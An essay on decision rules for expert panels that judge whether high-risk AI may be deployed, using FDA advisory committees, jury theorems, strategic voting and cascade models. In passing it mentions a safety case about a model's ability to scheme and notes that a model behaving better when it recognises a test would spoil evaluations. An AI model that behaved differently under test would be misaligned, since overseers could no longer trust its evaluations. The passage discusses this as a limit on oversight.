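# Decision procedures for expert panels that judge whether high-risk AI may be deployed

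## What a panel on AI deployment has to decide

An expert panel is a group of outside specialists who study the evidence on a product and judge together whether it may be used. Regulators turn to such panels when a decision needs expertise their own staff lack. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines and medical devices, has 33 advisory committees, and much of the evidence on how expert panels behave comes from their meetings. Expert panels are newer in AI. The European Union already has a scientific panel that can warn regulators about a model, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines proposals to license the most advanced models roughly as the FDA licenses drugs. Few AI laws and proposals explain how the experts would reach a verdict.

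Deployment means making an AI system available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers, or only within the developer's own company. Internal use gets the least scrutiny. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the most advanced systems are often used internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

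As of December 2026, developers make most of these decisions themselves. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an internal safety group judges each deployment and may, but need not, ask outside experts for an opinion. Since June 2026, the US government has had a voluntary scheme for examining the models with the strongest hacking abilities for up to 30 days before release. The scheme gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

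### The question and the evidence

A panel has to decide whether the developer may release the system, to whom, and on what conditions, given the test results, the safeguards and the developer's own argument that the system is safe.

The test results show what the model did when evaluators tried to get something dangerous out of it, such as working help with a pathogen or an attack on a computer network. The model may be capable of more than this, because evaluators may have missed the best way to prompt it and somebody may later connect it to tools that make it stronger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to allow a safety margin for this, but Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often leave it out. Safeguards are measures meant to keep people from misusing the model's abilities, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and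 outputs, and checking who holds an account.

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. A safety case can leave that setting unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's case that its model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the document in releasing Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. A panel in that position would not know what deployment it was voting to permit.

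The panel also has to decide which kinds of release to allow. The developer of a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software could keep it in-house, give early access to the firms whose software is at risk so that they can patch first, offer it to everyone through its own servers, or publish the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. The same evidence can justify one of these options and rule out another. If the model looks harmless in biology but dangerous in hacking, the panel needs a rule for combining the two findings. Ziosi and colleagues found no settled view on whether a single unacceptable risk should block the whole release.

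### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A panel can err by allowing a system it should have refused (wrongful approval) or by refusing one it should have allowed (wrongful refusal).

How cautious to be depends on what each error costs, and ordinary decision theory makes the dependence exact. Let p be the chance, on everything the panel has seen, that the system is one to refuse. Call the cost of a wrongful approval A and the cost of a wrongful refusal R. Approving then carries an expected loss of p × A, and refusing one of (1 − p) × R, so approval is the better choice only while

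p < R / (A + R).

If a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal would do equal damage, the panel should refuse once the chance that the system is unsafe passes 50 per cent. If a wrongful approval would do nine times as much damage, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, and at ninety-nine times it falls to 1 per cent. Two members can therefore agree on every test result and still vote differently, because they weigh the harms differently. That weighing is partly a value judgment, on which a specialist in model testing has no special authority.

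Using the formula requires an estimate of p, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that one can be made for AI. The cases they list where drug-style approval fits badly include Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes, and risks that may spread from one party to others. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas the victims of a model that helps with cyberattacks may never have used it, so the number of users is a poor guide to the size of A.

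Much depends on whether anyone can reverse the decision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, tighten the filters or close an account, so a wrongful approval does only the damage that happens before somebody notices. That damage can still be large, and some of it, such as the theft of data, can't be undone. Once the weights are published, copies end up on machines the developer doesn't know about. It can't recall them, and anyone who has a copy can retrain it. Ziosi and colleagues cite a long line of work in which users restored, through further training and other methods, abilities that developers had tried to remove. For the same model, A is therefore larger for published weights than for access through the developer's servers, and a panel can consistently refuse the first and approve the second.

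Refusals look easier to undo than approvals, since the applicant can return with better evidence, but the applicant may give up first. The FDA turned down RP1, a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours, in July 2025 and again in April 2026, then approved it in August 2026. After the second refusal its maker, Replimune, repeated a warning that without timely approval the drug's development "will not be viable", according to RTTNews' *Replimune plunges as FDA issues second CRL for RP1 in advanced melanoma*. If the company had stopped then, the refusal would have been final in practice. It is still unclear which of these decisions, if any, was a mistake, because the FDA gave an accelerated approval, which may depend on a further trial confirming that patients benefit.

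Wrongful approvals are easier to count than wrongful refusals. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA committee meetings, treats a recommendation as an error if the drug later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, or if the FDA later added a boxed warning (a prominent statement of serious risk) to its label. The second test is loose, since a drug can deserve a boxed warning and still be worth having. There is no comparable record of wrongful refusals, because a drug that nobody sells neither injures nor cures anyone. A panel that hears only about its wrongful approvals is likely to grow too cautious.

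### What the designer of a panel can choose

Whoever sets up a panel has six things to settle.

1. Who sits. This includes the number of seats, the fields they cover, who appoints the members, and which ties to the developer disqualify a candidate.
2. What the authority asks. It can want one verdict on release, separate findings on each risk, or a probability. Somebody also has to write the question, and the wording can tilt the answer.
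3. How members discuss: what they read beforehand, whether the developer stays in the room, when the talking stops.
4. How they vote. They can announce their votes one after another or all at once, and approval can need a simple majority, two thirds or everyone.
5. What becomes public. A panel can publish its papers, a transcript and each member's vote, or only the tally. Some results of tests on weapons or hacking would help an attacker, so an AI panel cannot simply adopt full openness.
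6. Whether the result binds anyone. The panel may advise, or hold a veto, or the authority may have to give written reasons for an override, meaning a decision against the panel's vote.

A sensible answer to one of these questions often depends on the answer to another. For example, a simple majority may be enough when the panel only advises an agency that is free to reject its advice, but may be reckless when the panel's vote alone decides whether a model's weights are released on the internet.

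### How an FDA advisory committee meeting runs

The FDA's committee meeting on RP1, on 30 July 2026, shows how the agency has settled them. The FDA does not have to hold such a meeting. The director of the division reviewing a product usually decides whether to consult a committee, and the views of the agency's leaders change. George Tidmarsh, a former director of its drug centre, reportedly called meetings on individual drugs "redundant" (Worst Pills, Best Pills). By July 2026 the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had decided to hold them routinely again, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). Replimune's third application for RP1, after two refusals, prompted the July meeting. The FDA announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead.

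Members first receive two sets of briefing documents, one from the agency and one from the sponsor, the company that wants approval. Together these cover the trial data, the proposed label and the plans for monitoring the product once it is on sale. The agency also drafts the voting questions and, when it can, sends them with the documents. So members often know the agency staff's opinion before they arrive, and on RP1 that opinion was negative.

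The chair opens the meeting, officials call the roll, and someone reads out the members' conflicts of interest. According to NCATS's *Participate In FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, the sponsor usually presents its case next, followed by the FDA's reviewers. Members question both sides, and then anyone who has registered may speak at an open public hearing. At the hearing for RP1, patients and caregivers described living with advanced melanoma. FDA Law Blog's *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (2026) attributes the outcome of the vote largely to the severity of the disease as they conveyed it, the lack of alternatives, and a confirmatory trial that was already well under way. This is an informed observer's interpretation, and nobody can say how the panel would have voted without the hearing.

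The committee then discusses the agency's questions, usually at length. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) tells the chair to ask every member for their views, including those without a vote, before voting starts, and to clarify what the question means. The question should have few qualifiers and should not be leading. In another document, the FDA tells prospective members that their contributions to the discussion matter more than their votes.

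The RP1 committee voted on a narrower question than approval. Replimune's study had no comparison group, and the FDA wanted to know whether such a study could reliably measure how many patients responded and for how long, and whether RP1 had caused the responses. The committee voted 10 to 3 that the results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", in the words of CURE Today (2026). AJMC (2026) reported the same vote as one to recommend approval. News reports could similarly say that an AI panel had cleared a model when it had voted only on whether a test was sound.

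Members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously since 2007, when the agency stopped having them announce their votes in turn. After the count, the chair or an official reads out each member's name and vote, and members explain their reasons. The agency rejects secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds which opinion. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*, a quorum is normally more than half of the current voting members, decisions require a majority of the voting members present, and any member may file a separate minority report.

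The FDA makes the decision and is not bound by the committee's vote. It approved RP1 on 6 August, a week after the meeting. The committee did not endorse every treatment it reviewed that week. The day before the RP1 vote, it voted 9 to 3 against a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026).

### Standing and temporary members

An FDA committee usually has nine standing members, including the chair, who serve terms of one to four years. The agency can add temporary members for a particular meeting, either specialists in a field that the standing members do not cover or a patient with the disease. Standing members get used to the procedure and can compare one product with the last, and the agency usually appoints them before it knows which products will come up. Temporary members know the subject better, but the agency picks them when it already knows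 which product the committee will review, so it has more room to influence the result.

A few such seats can matter. In July 2026 the FDA asked its committee on pharmacy compounding, the mixing of medicines for individual patients, about seven peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The roster in FDA's *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee (PCAC) Meeting* (2026) lists 11 voting committee members and 8 temporary ones, several of them there for a single substance. A liver and gut specialist joined only for BPC-157, whose proposed uses included ulcerative colitis, and a dermatologist took that seat for KPV, a candidate for healing wounds. Fifteen people could vote on each. FDA staff had advised against all seven peptides, but the committee backed these two by 8 votes, the smallest possible majority of 15, to 6 with one abstention, according to DLA Piper's *Compounding at the crossroads*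 (2026).

Giving panel members regular seats does not guarantee their distance from the case either. The FDA announced the committee's membership on 29 June, less than four weeks before the meeting, and at least eight of the members were new. Orrick's *FDA Peptide Compounding Vote* (2026) predicted from the membership that the committee would probably back some or all of the peptides against the staff's advice, and the committee backed six of the seven.

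## How many votes approval should need: jury models and laboratory juries

BPC-157 and KPV each passed the pharmacy committee by 8 votes to 6. If the FDA had required a two-thirds majority, both would have failed on the same evidence and opinions. Mathematical models, most of them of criminal juries, can be used to calculate how many votes to require. The calculation needs estimates of how often members are right, how common unsafe systems are, and how the harm of approving an unsafe system compares with that of rejecting a safe one. The result changes a great deal if members tend to make the same mistakes.

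### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how likely a majority is to be right. He considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same chance q of choosing the correct one, and q is above one half. The voters are also independent: learning that one of them is right tells you nothing about whether another is. For an odd number n of voters, the chance that the majority is right is then

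P = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, and each term is the chance that exactly k of them are right. If each member of a panel of seven is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that exactly four are right is 22.7 per cent, for five it is 31.8, for six 24.7 and for all seven 8.2. The chance that a majority is right is the sum of these, 87.4 per cent. With fifteen members it is 95 per cent, and by Condorcet's theorem it keeps rising towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most of them come up correct.

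If q is below one half, the theorem implies that adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. This can happen even with good experts, because someone who is usually right may still be usually wrong about the cases that matter. Suppose that one system in ten is unsafe, and that each member recognises 95 per cent of the safe systems but only 40 per cent of the unsafe ones. Each member is then right 89.5 per cent of the time. Yet a panel of seven deciding by majority stops only 29 per cent of unsafe systems, a panel of fifteen stops 21 per cent, and a panel of 101 stops 2 per cent.

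The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a reason to expect this pattern, which it calls the problem of incredible truths. A true claim is hard to recognise when it is very specific. For example, a climate panel may easily see that temperatures will rise but not that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. The claim that a model can guide a novice through one particular dangerous procedure is similarly specific, while "nothing serious will happen" is vague and easy to believe.

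The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. For a deployment panel, this means that somebody must first define "unsafe", so that the members all judge the same thing.

### What a higher threshold buys

The seven members in the earlier example are each right 70 per cent of the time. If we assume for now that they judge safe and unsafe systems equally well, each votes to approve 70 per cent of safe systems and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. The table shows the effect of requiring more votes for approval. Its last column gives the range of losses for which each threshold is best if safe and unsafe systems are equally common. As before, A is the loss from a wrongful approval and R the loss from a wrongful refusal.

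| Votes needed, of seven | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Best when A/R lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 87.4% | 0.43 and 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 64.7% | 2.3 and 12.7 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 32.9% | 12.7 and 69 |
| 7 | 0.02% | 8.2% | 69 and 377 |

The ranges come from comparing each threshold with the next one up. Raising the threshold from four votes to five changes the decision only when exactly four members approve. That happens with 22.7 per cent of safe systems and 9.7 per cent of unsafe ones, a ratio of 7 to 3. The stricter rule therefore blocks seven additional safe systems for every three additional unsafe ones, and it is worth adopting if a wrongful approval does more than 7/3 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

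The general rule needs one more quantity, the chance u that a system is unsafe before anyone on the panel has voted. Each vote to approve multiplies the odds that the system is safe by q/(1 − q), and each vote to refuse divides them by the same amount. If k of n members vote to approve, the panel should approve when

(q / (1 − q))^(2k − n) > (u / (1 − u)) × (A / R).

Taking logarithms gives the number of votes needed:

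k > n/2 + ln[(u / (1 − u)) × (A / R)] / (2 × ln[q / (1 − q)]).

If a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a panel of seven members who are each right 70 per cent of the time should require five votes to approve. If a wrongful approval is ninety-nine times as bad, the panel should require all seven. But if only one system in ten is unsafe, those thresholds fall to four and five. A regulator that reviews only the most worrying models should therefore set a higher threshold than one that reviews every release, even if both give the two errors the same relative weight. Less reliable members also call for a higher threshold. If each member is right only 60 per cent of the time, the panel in the first example should require all seven votes instead of five.

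The exponent 2k − n is the number of votes for minus the number against, so in this model the strength of a result depends on its margin, not on its share of the panel. Votes of 5 to 2 and 9 to 6 are equally informative, although only the first reaches two thirds. If a rule requires two thirds and the panel later grows from seven members to fifteen, the margin needed for approval rises from three votes to five. Approval then requires stronger evidence than the rule's writers probably intended.

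The authority could also apply the same caution twice. The formula assumes that members vote for the answer they think more likely, and that only the threshold reflects how serious each kind of error is. If each member already refuses anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, and the authority also demands five votes of seven because wrongful approvals are so serious, their seriousness is counted twice. The authority would have to tell members whether to vote for the answer they think more likely or to take the seriousness of errors into account themselves.

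### Members of unequal skill

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing Group Judgmental Accuracy in the Presence of Interdependencies*, worked out how to count votes when some members are better than others. If the members are independent, the most accurate rule gives each of them a weight of

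w = ln[q / (1 − q)],

the logarithm of the odds that she is right. Somebody who is right half the time gets no weight. One who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, at 70 per cent it is 0.85, and at 90 per cent 2.20. The best member in that list counts for more than five of those at 60 per cent.

Suppose one member of a panel is right 90 per cent of the time and the other six are each right 60 per cent of the time. If all votes count equally, the majority is right 79.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than letting the strongest member decide alone. With the weights above, the strongest member prevails unless all six others disagree with her, and the panel is right 90.1 per cent of the time.

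This large gain from weighting votes depends on having rated her correctly. If she is no better than the others, the weighted panel is right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a simple majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that any proxy for competence may mislead, and the obvious proxies for an AI panel are seniority and reputation. A record of how past judgments turned out would be a better basis, but new panels don't have one.

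A more practical use of the weights is to measure how much evidence a dissenting vote provides. The members in the earlier example, who recognise 95 per cent of safe systems and 40 per cent of unsafe ones, vote to refuse eight times as often when a system is unsafe as when it is safe. An objection from such a member is therefore strong evidence, but her approval is weak evidence because she also approves most unsafe systems. For a panel of seven such members whose errors are independent, unanimity is a good rule: it stops 97 per cent of unsafe systems and still approves 70 per cent of safe ones. For the evenly balanced members in the table, unanimity blocked more than nine in ten safe systems. Choosing between two thirds and unanimity therefore requires some idea of which way the members tend to err.

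### When every member reads the same evidence

If the FDA committee's members were independent and each right 70 per cent of the time, their vote of 10 to 3 on RP1 would, by the formula, multiply the odds in the drug's favour by 377. That number is not credible, because all thirteen had read the same two briefing documents about the same trial and so were not judging independently.

Simultaneous voting prevents herding, in which members follow earlier voters against their own assessment, but it does not prevent errors that come from a common source. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several such sources, including shared evidence, shared training or methods, and the heat in the room. When members share evidence, one member's error suggests that the evidence was misleading, which is a reason to expect the others to be wrong too.

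Suppose, for example, that the panel's evidence package is misleading in one case in ten. Each member is right 75 per cent of the time when the package is sound and 25 per cent of the time when it misleads. Averaged over all cases, each member is still right 70 per cent of the time. Except for the effect of the package, the members' errors are unrelated.

| Members | Majority right, if independent | Majority right, with one shared package |
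|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

The difference barely affects a panel of three. A large panel's accuracy levels off at 90 per cent, because adding members makes the majority more likely to reach the conclusion the package supports. In some versions of the example, a small panel does slightly better than 90 per cent because its members sometimes see through a misleading package, but a large panel loses that advantage.

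Sharing one evidence package weakens a strict threshold much more than it weakens a majority rule. With independent members, a rule requiring seven votes out of seven let through 0.02 per cent of unsafe systems. With the shared package it lets through 1.3 per cent, about sixty times as many, nearly all of them cases where the evidence made an unsafe system look safe. A unanimous vote multiplied the odds that a system was safe by 377 when the members were independent, but now multiplies them by just under nine. No vote by a panel of any size can multiply them by more than nine, because the package itself is only nine times as likely to be right as wrong. So if the odds were even beforehand and a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, no voting result would justify approval.

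All this follows from a correlation of only 0.11 between any two members' correctness, and a correlation that small would be hard to detect in a panel's voting record.

Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, described dependence by the correlations between pairs of voters and showed that a majority can still be right more often than its individual members if the average correlation is low enough. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) argue that Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to justify together. Independence becomes plausible if one looks only at cases where the common influences are the same, such as cases with equally good evidence. But in some of those groups of cases the evidence is misleading, and members are then right less often than a coin flip would be. If all the cases are pooled, members are competent on average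 but no longer independent.

Their own theorem keeps the first kind of independence but makes a weaker assumption about the members' competence. Their probability of being right must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. A larger group is still more reliable than a smaller one, but its accuracy levels off at the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it is neutral.

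I take this to be the part of the jury literature that matters most for AI.

The tests a panel is shown limit its accuracy, and as the first section described, those tests can miss what a model can do. Beyond a modest panel size, then, money does more good spent on a second evaluation than on more members. If two evaluations each mislead one time in ten, independently, and both indicate that a system is safe, together they multiply the odds that it is safe by 81. Independence is again a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of several doctors who each test a patient for a virus, where a peculiarity of the patient's body could spoil every test. A model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test would likewise spoil both evaluations.

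### Voting for the one case in which a vote decides

So far we have assumed that every member votes sincerely, for what she believes. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that this is not always rational, even when all members want the same thing. In their model, sincere voting by everyone is generally not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one member could do better by changing only her own behaviour.

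Suppose a panel of seven must be unanimous to approve, and one member thinks the system is unsafe. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other six all approve. In that case, if the others are voting honestly, there are six favourable readings against her one unfavourable reading, and with even odds at the start the system is 69 times as likely to be safe as unsafe. She should therefore vote to approve a system she believes is unsafe, unless she thinks a wrongful approval is more than 69 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

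The others can reason in the same way. But if they all approved regardless of their own readings, she would learn nothing from their six votes and should rely on her own reading. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out the equilibrium for criminal juries. In their model, conviction corresponds to approval, so convicting an innocent person corresponds to approving an unsafe system. In equilibrium, jurors who think the defendant is innocent sometimes vote to convict.

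In their model of a panel of seven with equal costs, members with an unfavourable reading vote to approve 70 per cent of the time under unanimity. The panel then approves 19 per cent of unsafe systems and 52 per cent of safe ones. Unanimity is worse on both counts than a simple majority of members voting honestly, which approves 12.6 per cent of unsafe systems and 87.4 per cent of safe ones. As the panel grows without limit, the share of unsafe systems approved tends to about 23 per cent under unanimity and to zero under majority rule.

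These numbers depend heavily on how bad the members think each kind of error is. If they think a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection, those with an unfavourable reading approve only 23 per cent of the time, and the panel approves about 0.5 per cent of unsafe systems. That is still about twenty times the rate under honest voting, but lower than the 2.9 per cent when five votes of seven are enough. However, unanimity then approves only 16 per cent of safe systems.

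The incentive to vote against one's own reading disappears when the threshold fits the cost ratio. With a cost ratio of nine and a requirement of five votes, a member's vote decides the outcome only if the other six split 4 to 2. If her own reading is favourable, the count of readings is 5 to 2 and the odds are 12.7 to 1, above the 9 to 1 needed to approve. If it is unfavourable, the count is 4 to 3 and the odds are only 2.3 to 1. Either way, she does best by voting honestly. The threshold formula therefore also makes honest voting rational, which agrees with the general finding in the Stanford Encyclopedia that a careful choice of rule can make sincere voting rational again.

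Feddersen himself called the theory "an abstract mathematical model and not a claim about how people actually reason", according to Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that voters may value sincerity for its own sake, and that even a slight concern for it outweighs strategy when a single vote hardly ever decides the outcome. This last point is weaker for a small panel than for an electorate. Under majority rule, one member's vote decides the outcome when the other six members of our panel split evenly, and the chance of that is 18.5 per cent.

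However, institutions can strengthen the motive for honesty. FDA committee members explain their votes in public, so a member who voted for a drug she thought dangerous would have to invent her reasons. The committee's vote is also only advice, so a single vote never clearly decides the outcome. Strategic voting is a more serious worry for a panel whose vote is binding.

### Coughlan's defence of unanimity

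Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that the model left out two ordinary features of a jury, one of which is the mistrial. In forty-nine American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split jury is hung (Povilonis 2026). A lone dissenter therefore does not force an acquittal, and the case may be retried.

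This changes the member's reasoning, because her vote can now decide the outcome in two cases. She can complete or block an approval if the other six approve, and a refusal if the other six refuse. Suppose each of the seven members reads the evidence correctly 70 per cent of the time and the prior odds are even. When her own reading is unfavourable, the other six are then more than twice as likely to all refuse as to all approve. If the stakes in the two cases are similar, she should vote as she believes.

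Coughlan's other addition was limited communication, such as a trial vote before the one that counts. Members can then learn what the others think instead of inferring it by assuming their own vote is decisive. For each addition, he found general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity then avoids errors better than any other rule.

A deployment panel could copy both by holding a non-binding vote first and by requiring unanimity to refuse as well as to approve, with a split leading to further tests and another vote. For the developer, this delay amounts to a temporary refusal if the model is unreleased, but the company may keep using a model it already uses internally. The non-binding vote works best when members agree on how bad wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals are. A member who considers a wrongful approval a hundred times as bad as her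 colleagues do has a reason to hide from them that she reads the evidence as favourable.

### Juries in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with groups of three and six people. A jar filled mostly with red or mostly with blue balls stood in for the defendant. Each participant privately drew one ball, which matched the jar's main colour 70 per cent of the time, and the group then voted on that colour. The researchers varied the group size, whether conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether a non-binding vote came first.

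Participants voted strategically under unanimity, sometimes voting to convict when their ball pointed to innocence. Without a preliminary vote, they did so 36 per cent of the time in groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of six, compared with theoretical predictions of 31 and 65 per cent. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

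Arithmetic shows how both results can hold. In a group of six, the predicted rate of 65 per cent would lead a unanimous jury to convict about 19 per cent of innocent defendants, against 7 per cent for an honest majority of four. At the observed 48 per cent, a unanimous jury would convict between 6 and 7 per cent. Because all six people must vote to convict, a moderate difference in how each of them votes makes a large difference to the verdict. Ordinary mistakes also make conviction less likely, since one accidental vote to acquit prevents it. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the verdicts once they used a model in which people make errors, but less often when they have more to lose.

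This considerably weakens the case against unanimity. The claim that unanimity produces more wrongful approvals assumes that members pretend at nearly the calculated rate. These participants, who had a simple problem and knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, pretended less often than that. The result does not affect the other objection, that unanimity blocks a great many safe systems.

In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) tested how discussion affects group decisions. Groups of nine faced the same kind of problem with jars and decided by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. In some groups everyone wanted the correct answer, while in others the members' interests conflicted. Without discussion, the three rules gave significantly different results, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion considerably reduced these differences and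 improved the groups' decisions under every rule.

If nine people with the same interests tell each other what they drew, they all have the same nine pieces of evidence and little left to disagree about, so the number of votes required hardly matters. The majority colour among nine draws identifies the jar 90 per cent of the time. The theory of strategic voting had assumed that members could learn from one another only through the vote.

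The voting threshold may still matter for a panel that deliberates. The participants had nine independent draws to pool, while the members of an expert panel mostly read the same documents before they meet. In general, groups whose members already know the same things and think alike gain little from deliberation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Experts from different fields do have things to tell each other, but these are mostly interpretations, which are harder to convey than the colour of a ball. They may also disagree about how harmful each of the two errors would be, and sharing evidence won't settle that disagreement.

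Talking also takes time. Seral designed an experiment with groups of five in which communication has a cost, and argues that the differences between voting rules should then return, because members will talk only until they reach the agreement the rule requires. If so, a panel that needs four votes of seven may stop talking once it has four, while a requirement of six would keep the same people talking longer.

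## The FDA's change from sequential to simultaneous voting

Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA committees voted one at a time, and discussion continued during the vote. The chair called on members seat by seat, and each gave their name and vote, with reasons if they wished. The chair and an agency official drew up the seating plan, which set the voting order, though the chair could reverse the direction for the next question. *Do Expert Panelists Herd* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a doctor who had to vote first at a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

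Since 1 August 2007 the FDA's advisory committees have voted simultaneously, at first by raising hands and later by pressing electronic buttons, and members explain their votes only after the count. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* takes the date from meeting transcripts, because the FDA changed its practice before it issued draft guidance in November 2007 and final guidance in August 2008. The guidance is only a recommendation, and *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes revising it to eliminate sequential voting. The proposal followed interviews with 30 current and former committee members in 2024.

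### Why the FDA changed the rule

The FDA gave three reasons for the change. Early votes might create momentum, especially in front of a passionate audience. A remark by a member or an official during the vote might sway members who had not yet voted. Such remarks might also change the question's meaning, so that members were not all answering the same question.

The FDA was also under political pressure. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of missing the drug's dangers. In February 2005 a joint committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, which caused a scandal. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that critics suspected members of conforming to one another in ways that suited the drug companies, and that the many unanimous votes strengthened this suspicion. The Tan Sheet's *FDA advisory committee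 changes* (2007) describes the new voting method as one of several reforms that followed advice from the Institute of Medicine and pressure from Congress.

The transcripts support the FDA's worry about the question changing its meaning. Urfalino and Costa read the records of 38 votes from the two and a half years before the change and found many "yes, but" answers. Of the 17 votes for Vioxx, one was for a lower dose, one was for children only, and two were for unspecified restrictions. Officials counted all four as yes. Without them, the result would have been 13 for and 15 against.

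At a 2006 meeting on giving the painkiller Celebrex to children with arthritis, Dr Morris asked whether he could vote yes for short-term use and no for long-term use. The chair insisted on a plain yes or no, and he voted no. Four others said yes for the short term only, and their votes counted as yes. The official result was 8 to 7 against, with one abstention. If the chair had counted those four votes as no, like Morris's, the result would have been 12 to 3 against. Urfalino and Costa found that qualified answers like these could have changed the outcome of only one of the 38 votes, the one on Vioxx, because most of the others were so lopsided.

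### How rational members come to follow one another

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch made the momentum argument precise by showing that people who decide in turn may ignore their own information, even if all of them are rational. The FDA cited Banerjee's paper in its guidance. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain the simplest version using Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, whom we can treat here as members of an expert panel.

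Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, each member reads the evidence correctly 70 per cent of the time, and each wants her own vote to be right. Ann votes first. Her reading is favourable and she has no other information, so she approves. Bob votes next and can infer Ann's reading from her vote. If his reading is also favourable, he approves. If it is unfavourable, the two readings cancel out and he tosses a coin.

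Carol votes third. She has heard two approvals, but her own reading is unfavourable. Ann's approval certainly reflects a favourable reading, while Bob's may have come from the coin. If the product is safe, the chance that the first two members both approve is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595,

and if it is unsafe the chance is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195.

The two approvals therefore make the odds about 3.05 to 1 that the product is safe. Carol's unfavourable reading divides those odds by 7/3, which leaves 1.31 to 1, or a 57 per cent chance that it is safe, so she approves it despite her own reading.

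She would also have approved if her reading had been favourable, so Dan learns nothing from her vote. He faces the same choice she did, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade, in which each member has good reason to vote the same way whatever her own reading, so the panel gets no new information.

If p is the chance that a single reading is right, the chance that the eventual cascade is right is

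p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

For p = 0.7 this comes to 75.3 per cent. A majority vote by a sequential panel is right that often whether the panel has seven members or seventy. If the seven members voted simultaneously and honestly, their majority would be right 87.4 per cent of the time, as the previous section showed.

The damage to unanimous votes is worse. In the cascade model, seven members all agree in 79 per cent of cases, compared with about 8 per cent when members vote independently. A unanimous approval in the cascade only triples the odds that the product is safe, whereas one from independent members multiplies them by 377. About a quarter of the cascade's unanimous votes are wrong. An authority that didn't know the members had voted in turn would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence from a unanimous approval.

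The order of voting can decide the outcome. A panel of two members with favourable readings and five with unfavourable ones approves by seven votes to none if the two vote first, and refuses by seven to none if the five vote first.

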